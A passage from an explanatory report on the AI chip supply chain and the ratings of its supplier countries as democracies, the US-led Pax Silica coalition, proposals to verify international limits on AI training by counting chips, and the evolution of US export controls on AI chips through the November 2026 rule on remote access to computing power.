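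|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Design, software, equipment | Electoral democracy, close to liberal | Free | Flawed democracy |
| Taiwan | Fabrication, packaging | Liberal democracy | Free | Full democracy |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Liberal democracy | Free | Flawed democracy |
| Japan | Equipment, materials | Liberal democracy | Free | Full democracy |
| Netherlands | EUV machines | Liberal democracy | Free | Full democracy |
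| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for EUV | Liberal democracy | Free | Full democracy |
| Mexico | Server assembly | Electoral autocracy, borderline | Partly free | Hybrid regime |
| Malaysia | Packaging, data centres | Electoral democracy, borderline | Partly free | Flawed democracy |
| India, Singapore | Data centres | Electoral autocracies | Partly free | Flawed democracies |
| Vietnam | Packaging, electronics assembly | Closed autocracy | Not free | Authoritarian |
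| UAE, Qatar, Saudi Arabia | Data centres, investment | Closed autocracies | Not free | Authoritarian |
| China | Raw materials, its own chip industry | Closed autocracy | Not free | Authoritarian |

All three organisations rate the six main suppliers as democracies or as free, so democracies do hold the supply chain's chokepoints. The United States is the weakest case on V-Dem's scale, where in 2025 it lost its rating as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. Its score for how well Congress restrains the president fell by a third, to the lowest level in over a century, while its scores for elections stayed stable. Nord and colleagues count only six countries since 2000 with a larger one-year fall in liberal democracy, and all six had a coup.

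These ratings depend on expert judgment, and within V-Dem's margin of error, the United States may still belong in the higher category. The EIU has rated the United States a flawed democracy since 2016. The EIU also downgraded South Korea for 2024, when the president declared martial law and parliament voted within hours to end it.

### Servers and data centres outside the group

The later stages of the supply chain are less firmly in democratic hands. Foxconn and other companies assemble AI servers in Mexico, which V-Dem rates just below its threshold for democracy. Malaysia and Vietnam package and test chips, and the Malaysian state of Johor has become one of Asia's main data-centre regions. None of these countries controls a chokepoint, but whoever hosts the chips can decide who uses them.

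The United States hosted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). China had 14% and the European Union less than 5%. Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres combined seem to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. South Korea supplies most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, yet the study found no major AI cluster operating there.

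These figures count clusters by location, and ownership is even more concentrated. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. A country that hosts an American company's data centre has some power to tax and inspect it, but still depends on foreign chips and software updates.

The chipmaking countries can fairly be called democracies, but democracy doesn't explain how they came to dominate the industry. Samsung entered the memory business in 1983, under a military-backed government, and TSMC opened in early 1987, months before Taiwan lifted martial law. The suppliers can deny chips to a buyer because there are few of them. Security ties with the United States come closest to explaining who cooperates and who may buy. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany have defence treaties with Washington, and Taiwan, which has none, relies on American weapons.

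### Denying tools of war and repression

Khan and Flynn proposed refusing chips to China's military and surveillance agencies because, they claimed, advanced weapons and many new surveillance tools need state-of-the-art chips.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain why AI might be especially useful to an autocrat. Economic growth has required skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and an effective army can become a rival centre of power. AI could make a ruler less dependent on skilled workers and the army. It also makes surveillance cheaper, and many autocracies, including China, already spend as much on domestic security as on external defence.

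This argument is a forecast about advanced AI. Face recognition and automated message censorship need far less computing power than training a leading model, and can run on older or Chinese-made chips. Withholding the best chips is therefore more likely to affect future systems than existing surveillance.

The argument also assumes that democracies will use the chips better than autocracies would, but democracies have misused automated systems too. The Dutch tax authority chose which childcare benefit claims to check using a self-learning program that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many fell deep into debt. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Few autocracies would have allowed elections and a free press to make the government answer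 for the harm, as they did here, though they didn't prevent it.

Governments also change faster than supply chains. A newcomer might need 15 to 20 years to replace ASML, while V-Dem's rating of the United States changed in one year. The number of liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025. The case for having today's democracies control the chips therefore depends partly on what later governments in those countries might do with the same power.

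Another objection is that the chips go to friendly autocracies too. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building large data centres with American partners. In January 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. According to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026), the UAE's minister of state said that membership gave the country access to technology many others lack and confirmed it as a trusted partner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour working with the Gulf states, but warn that these governments have close ties to Beijing and want to use AI for surveillance and social control.

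Supporters of these sales can reply that American companies will run many of the data centres, and that the Gulf states would otherwise turn to China. These may be good reasons to sell, but they are based on rivalry with China and offer no protection to people whom a Gulf government puts under surveillance.

### Keeping a lead

One argument for a democratic lead is that countries with many data centres and leading developers can decide which safety tests a model must pass and which uses to prohibit. If most computing power is in democracies, their voters and courts will have some influence over those decisions.

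The case is also about accidents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that autocracies are more likely to develop AI dangerously because they suppress dissent and bad news, as the Soviet Union did before the Chernobyl disaster. They also say that a close race would push democracies to cut corners on safety, while a clear lead would let them take more care. But democracies also have cover-ups. The operator of Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant had falsified inspection records for years before the 2011 accident.

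Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe another use for a lead. If the United States stayed ahead through strict chip controls and very good protection against model theft, it could regulate the most advanced AI by domestic law alone, without an agreement with China, at least in the short term.

A country can use a lead in AI to be careful only by slowing down, and slowing down uses up the lead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that during an American pause, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead over China also doesn't stop American companies from racing each other.

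Scher and colleagues object on more fundamental grounds. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, expects that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) could wipe out humanity if companies build it with current methods. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make it safe, so it would be as dangerous in a democracy as anywhere else. Anyone who accepts this argument has reason to see a race for the lead as part of the danger, while those who think the main threat is a hostile government with powerful AI will give the lead more weight.

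Phillips-Robins and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They want democracies to gain ground relative to autocracies and say that AI construction as a whole doesn't need to speed up. Yet most of their advice to democracies is about building data centres faster, and China could respond by building faster too. The plan would make AI safer only if governments used the time they gained to introduce and enforce safety rules.

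### Keeping production narrow so that chips can be counted

A third argument is that the narrow supply chain offers a way to verify an international agreement limiting AI training. Scher and colleagues have drafted such an agreement, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would have banned that training run.

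Inspectors can't see a training run from outside, but they can count chips. The draft would therefore move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored data centre. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Reaching the limit would take them

10²⁴ ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

A developer who wanted to break the agreement in a few months would need many more chips and would have to hide them all.

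New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few factories (fabs) make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes that inspectors register each AI chip at the fab and track it through testing and packaging until someone installs it in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers outside the system and stop production at any fab that inspectors couldn't monitor.

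*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares controls on AI chips with nuclear controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, lists items that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have between one and three, so a new agreement on chips would need active help from only a handful of supplier countries.

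Existing chips are a much harder problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres of only about 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of that size is more than 600 times the largest unmonitored cluster that the draft agreement would allow. Better algorithms make this harder by reducing the number of chips a violator needs to hide.

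None of this requires the chipmaking countries to be democracies. The count would work as well if the only advanced fabs were in an autocracy that admitted inspectors as it would with fabs in Taiwan, and it would work worse if ten democracies had such fabs and one refused inspections. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) accordingly recommends that governments send chipmaking equipment only to places likely to comply with future verification. Democracy might help a little, since verification plans rely partly on whistleblowers, who are safer where courts are independent.

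Export controls can help or hinder such an agreement. Scher and Thiergart point out that controls keep chips concentrated in a few countries, so fewer governments have to take part. But smuggled chips often leave no reliable records, and controls give China another reason to build a separate supply chain. That supply chain would be compatible with the agreement only if China opened its factories to inspectors.

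### Chinese views

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, quoted by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, call chips "the one and only physical basis" of AI development.

Chinese officials reject dividing the world into democracies and autocracies. A government white paper of December 2021 calls China's system a "whole-process people's democracy". The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023, opposes forming exclusive groups along ideological lines and using technological monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies.

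Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who is now at Tsinghua, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that worsening relations with the United States were damaging cooperation on AI risks.

China has an interest in ending controls aimed at it, and it uses chokepoints too, having required licences to export gallium and germanium since 2023. Even so, its objection affects any plan to count chips, because such a plan needs Chinese consent. Beijing has little reason to admit foreign inspectors if it believes the controls are meant to keep democracies permanently ahead.

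### Why joint action is difficult

Suppose two countries make a tool that China wants. If both refuse to sell it, both are safer. If only one refuses, China can buy the tool from the other, and the country that refused loses the sale. Each government therefore has reason to wait for the other, even if both would prefer a joint ban.

This problem is more serious for some products than others. It barely arises with EUV machines, because no other country can replace a sale the Netherlands refuses. Restricting high-bandwidth memory requires South Korea and the United States to cooperate. For most other chipmaking equipment, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all have to refuse sales, and Chinese toolmakers may still supply some of what they withhold.

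The costs also fall unevenly. A government whose main exporter depends on Chinese customers loses more than one whose companies can easily sell elsewhere, though both get similar security benefits. Belfield attributes the cooperation so far to shared worry about China and to alliance politics. The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted their own equipment controls in 2023, after US pressure.

Countries that host data centres can undercut the group too. Belfield warns of "compute havens", which would use weak rules to attract AI developers, as tax havens use low taxes to attract companies. Belfield proposes that suppliers agree to sell advanced chips only to countries that meet common safety standards. The threat to stop deliveries would remain strong because stockpiled chips become outdated within a few years. But Gulf states that already import many chips might resent such conditions, and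 each supplier would have to give up sales to any state that refused them.

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank.

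The Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the most important suppliers, have had a looser connection. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but wasn't among the seven signatories, and the European Commission signed for the whole EU in June 2026. Taiwan started as a guest, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank.

In November 2026 ten members signed a further statement, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. V-Dem rates three of the ten as liberal democracies (Australia, Japan and South Korea), three as electoral democracies (the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel) and four as autocracies (India, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE). The EIU would count only Qatar and the UAE as authoritarian. The declaration calls its signatories "aligned partners" and doesn't mention democracy.

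American officials haven't presented Pax Silica as a league of democracies. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, called it a "real coalition of capabilities". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* finds that members appear to have been chosen for what they can contribute and that the initiative is more transactional than the Biden administration's policies.

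Pax Silica has done little so far to solve the problem of joint action. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the founding declaration as non-binding. In the San Francisco Declaration, members promise to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" and propose five working groups, but they don't commit to a common list of restricted goods. For now, a member could sell China something the others withhold without breaking any Pax Silica rule. Some commentators in India see the group as a club that could enforce chokepoints, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

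### A democratic compute coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call Pax Silica a good first step but think it may rely too heavily on the Gulf for data centres. They propose a loose network of democracies that would build more data centres, invest in each other's projects and coordinate safety research and supply chains. It would need no formal organisation. Members could give each other preferential access to advanced chips, which would steer construction towards democracies.

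Construction speed affects the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre more than electricity prices or taxes do, according to a model covering ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay would cut about $550 million from the project's value of roughly $10 billion, while doubling the price of electricity would cut $441 million. Getting a project running takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

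The UAE therefore came first in the model and the United States second. These results don't account for the 2026 war with Iran, during which two Amazon data centres in the UAE were struck in March. In the paper's scenario for a long war, the UAE drops to sixth. The estimates are uncertain because many costs are secret and the construction times come from only a few projects, but the large gap between the fastest and slowest countries is probably real.

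Allies would also add electricity. In 2023 China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours, the United States 4,300, India 1,900 and the Gulf states together just over 800. The paper calculates that adding America's main allies narrows the gap with China considerably, and that adding India as well puts the coalition well ahead. It describes India as a democracy, and the EIU rates India a flawed democracy. V-Dem rates it an electoral autocracy, and by that standard the coalition's clear lead in electricity would depend on a country that isn't a democracy.

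## How export controls on AI chips work

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) often stop Pax Silica members from selling AI chips to China, even when a foreign company makes the chips abroad. Pax Silica itself doesn't stop these sales. BIS has rewritten the EAR's rules on AI chips almost every year since 2022, usually because the previous version had left Chinese buyers another way to get computing power.

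### The product, the destination and the buyer

An exporter begins with the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled product a code. AI chips above certain performance limits have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. Some goods on the list for other reasons, such as encryption equipment, can also contain these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security added special entries for such goods under nine other codes in its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*.

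The exporter then looks up the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, where BIS worries that goods could be passed on to China or other embargoed countries. Countries that also belong to certain groups of close partners are exempt.

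An exporter also needs a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese cloud company can't avoid the rule by ordering through its Singapore subsidiary. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 because its decision not to enforce a later rule had left exporters unsure whether the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

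End-use rules concern what the buyer will do with the goods, and usually apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of such use, so ignoring obvious warning signs is no defence.

The Entity List names companies and other organisations that BIS considers a security risk. Exporters need a licence to supply them, and BIS generally reviews applications under a presumption of denial. In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities are investigating for suspected chip smuggling, along with its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

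A listed company can try to buy through an affiliate with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations, but it suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce with China. The 50% rule was due to return on November 10, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025).

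If an exporter needs a licence, its chances of getting one depend on the review policy. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS currently applies a presumption of denial to most sales of AI chips to China and other D:5 countries, but reviews some less powerful chips for China case by case. For D:1 and D:4 countries it applies a presumption of approval, which means it grants the licence unless it finds a strong reason not to.

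The fine for breaking the rules can be up to twice the value of the goods. Applied Materials paid that maximum, about $252 million, in February 2026 for sending chipmaking equipment through South Korea to a listed Chinese company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*.

### How US law reaches chips made abroad

Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so a rule that covered only shipments from American ports would miss many of them. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by extending US law to certain foreign goods made directly with American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with American technology. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out that the goods need not contain American parts or ever enter the United States.

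Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, which ships the finished chips straight from Taiwan to China. The company's engineers probably used software from Synopsys or Cadence, and TSMC's fab contains machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Because of this US technology, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver the chip if it exceeds the 3A090 limits.

The United States can apply its export controls to chips made abroad because of its position in the supply chain. American companies sell most of the world's chip-design software and several kinds of essential equipment, so practically every leading-edge chip is a direct product of US technology. A foundry could escape these controls only by replacing all of that equipment and software, which would take many years. Foundries also have a strong reason to obey, because the US government could cut off their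 supply of new machines, spare parts and software updates.

The same principle can cover much simpler goods when the buyer is on the Entity List. Germany's Bosch sold Huawei about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software between 2020 and 2024. The sensors have ordinary uses in phones and cars, but under the foreign direct product rule Bosch needed a US licence to sell them to Huawei. Bosch reported itself, and in June 2026 it agreed to a $36 million penalty.

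The rule is much weaker against companies that Washington has already cut off. SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei partly on American machines it already owns. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US law. The warning might deter a data-centre operator in Malaysia, but Huawei's customers inside China have little reason to comply.

### Total processing performance and performance density

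BIS needs limits that apply to chips of different designs. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers.

The 2 is there because each step consists of two operations. TPP is therefore the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. Where a chip supports several number formats, the one with the highest result counts. Speeds that assume sparsity don't count. For the H100 and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, the 8-bit figures give

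H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368.

The H200 has the same processor die as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832.

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around. Nvidia could cut the H100's design into four smaller chips with a TPP of 3,958 each, and a customer could buy four times as many. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres. (Only dies from modern nodes, roughly 16 nm and below, count towards the area.) All three chips have a die of 814 mm²:

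H100 and H200: 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

H20: 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9.

The quarter-size chips would have the same density as the H100. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has fallen under 3A090 if it meets any of the conditions below. Category 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips. BIS created an exception for chips in 3A090.b that lets exporters ship them if they notify the agency in advance and it doesn't object.

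| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of 2,368 stays outside both categories only if its die is larger than 740 mm² (2,368 ÷ 3.2), which is close to the largest size that manufacturers can make. Because of the density limit, a company selling China a fairly capable chip must use as much silicon as it would for a far better one.

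The controls cover chips for other markets, such as gaming, only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card had a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

### October 2022: the A800 and H800

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (quoted in Mondaq, *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*, 2022). Previously, the country had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies.

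The first rule followed on October 7. It covered chips that met thresholds for both processing and data transfer. The processing score, calculated in much the same way as TPP, had to be at least 4,800. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists the data-transfer threshold as at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, not counting memory. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second over its links to other GPUs.

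A chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits for both arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia reduced the link speed, which was easier to change. It slowed the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same to the H100, whose links run at 900 gigabytes per second, and called that version the H800. Both versions kept their full speed in AI arithmetic.

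BIS had reason to choose link speed as a criterion because it matters a great deal in training, but engineers can partly make up for slow links. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and used 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication. This left fewer blocks for arithmetic, but the model was still close to the frontier.

### October 2023: the H20

A year later, BIS dropped the link-speed test and introduced performance density, as Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023) describes. The A800 and H800 now exceeded the limit on TPP alone. The same rule extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

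Some companies had asked for more notice of rule changes. BIS replied in the 2023 rule that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. Those buyers were still able to buy Nvidia's redesigned chips legally for a year.

Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP is just under the limit of 2,400 and about 15% of the H100's. The new rule no longer restricted link speed, and the controls had never restricted memory speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full 900-gigabyte-per-second links and faster memory than the H100's.

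That made the H20 poor for training but good for answering users. With the 60-gigabyte model from the earlier example, the H20's faster memory allows up to about 67 tokens per second for one user, compared with 56 on the H100. The H100 is still much better at serving many users at once, because the H20's arithmetic units become the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous conversations (148 trillion 16-bit operations per second ÷ 4 trillion bytes per second), compared with 295 for the H100.

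| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
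| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 22 | 1,800 | 8.0 | Presumption of denial |

BIS knew that companies would design chips to fit within its limits. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the 2023 rule created a "grey zone" of chips that exporters had to report in advance, so that BIS could restrict them later. The rule did not restrict the H20 or place it in this zone.

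### Memory, foundries and the AI Diffusion Rule

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the control list. The control applies to stacks that transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of their area, a limit that every HBM stack then in production exceeded. The foreign direct product rule extended the control to Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea. BIS was targeting China's own AI chips, which depended on imported HBM. The control didn't cover memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20, with its 96 gigabytes of HBM, remained legal to export. The same set of rules extended US law to much more foreign-made chipmaking equipment.

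A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules for foundries. TSMC had discovered that Huawei's AI processors contained dies it had made for another Chinese design company. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that a logic chip from an advanced node is a restricted AI chip. They can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the designer or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100.

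The Biden administration's last and broadest measure was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 15, 2025. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits, and China and other embargoed countries remained largely cut off. The other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, would each be limited to about 790 million TPP through 2027, or 50,000 H100s, though approved data-centre companies could exceed this. Small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

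Companies were supposed to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, which it said would burden American companies and offend countries in the second tier. It had no replacement ready. Reuters notes that data centres multiplied in places such as Singapore over the next 18 months, and that Chinese companies could rent computing power there.

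### From the H20 ban to the H200 rule

BIS can impose a new control without publishing a rule by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular goods or customers. In April 2025 the government used this power to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. This was the first US limit on finished AI chips to include memory speed as a criterion.

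The ban didn't last. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips it had banned. On December 8, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would receive 25%.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 policy into law in January 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at 20,919. The B200 exceeds both limits.

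Applicants also have to certify that:

- the exports won't delay any order from an American customer or take foundry capacity needed for American orders;
- the total TPP sent to China and Macau won't exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product;
- the chips aren't for military or intelligence users, who won't get remote access to them either;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, before export.

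Under the 50% limit, if American customers have bought a million H200s, Nvidia can send China up to 500,000. A chip made only for China, like the A800, has no US sales, so its quota under this type of licence would be zero.

The condition on foundry capacity is harder to apply. TSMC can't meet all the demand for its advanced nodes, and it makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on closely related processes. Few newly made H200s could qualify under a strict reading. Yet the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Some may have come from existing stock, but the total is so large that BIS seems to have applied the condition loosely.

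The laboratory tests also give the government a way to collect its 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. But chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, so the government can tax them as imports. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips with the same performance limits. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial.

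Under the rule, Chinese companies could apply for H200s for use in China with some hope of success, but an application to send the same chips to their data centres in Malaysia faced a presumption of denial. In practice, they could rent chips in Malaysia, so they didn't need to own them there.

When BIS issued the January rule, it also abandoned Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead. The H200 was then one generation behind Blackwell, so the United States was again trying to stay only a generation or so ahead.

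### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS released its rule on rented computing power on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

Its central provision is a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies based in China or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. In H100s, that is

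12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

National Law Review (2026) gives the same number and calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s would also exceed the limit. At Nvidia's stated speed for Rubin, 86 chips, slightly more than one full rack, would exceed it. Because the limit is fixed in TPP, it will allow fewer chips with each new generation.

At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about 127 days. The 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in the earlier example would take them about five years. The limit therefore allows research and the training of modest models, but not frontier models.

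BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if only software connects them. A data-centre company therefore can't avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. Unconnected sites apparently count separately. The limit could therefore constrain inference less than training, because a company can serve different users from different sites, while the chips in a large training run have to keep exchanging data.

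The rule also covers indirect access. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, that capacity counts towards the limit.

BIS now expects a company selling chips to a foreign data centre to obtain the data centre's records of who its users are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping.

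The obligations continue after delivery. A data centre that buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company needs a licence for the change, because BIS treats it as a new transfer. Data centres that were already supplying a "significant" amount of computing power to such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS hasn't defined "significant", but A&O Shearman suggests it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. BIS will review the applications case by case, so the rule may be anything from a near-ban to a registration system.

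The one exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which only rank, filter or suggest products or content, such as the next video in a social media app. It doesn't cover any system that also generates text, images, video or software, so a Chinese retailer can still rent a large cluster abroad to recommend products, but not to run a chatbot. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. Many chips can do both jobs, so BIS will depend heavily on what data centres report.

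The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the local customer is, because BIS considers smuggling through these countries a particular risk. The Commerce Department can add more countries. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports all such shipments every month. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that BIS has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

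The UAE gets easier terms. Since July 2026 its government and approved companies have been able to receive AI chips without a licence, in recognition of military cooperation with the United States and promised investment.

The rule also covers chips that companies design themselves and order from a foundry. The foundry now needs a licence to deliver certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the designer has a recognised status. This affects friendly countries too. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS hasn't already approved (*Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

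The largest gap in the export controls is that they don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have never been exported.

### Does BIS have the authority?

Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technology. BIS used to advise that the service of providing computing power "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider sends the user none of these things. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over such services. The House passed the bill, but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that BIS has the authority for every part of the November rule.

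BIS can reply that it is regulating the chips rather than the service. The Export Control Reform Act lets it control transfers within a foreign country, and the EAR count a change in how someone uses a controlled item as a transfer. This argument is fairly strong when a seller ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese companies, but weaker when a foreign company already owns the chips and signs up a new customer.

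BIS's reading of its older rules is more doubtful. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this requirement "is not, and has never been limited" to chips that such a company receives, and that it also covers chips in someone else's data centre if a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. BIS adds that companies that have violated the requirement should report themselves.

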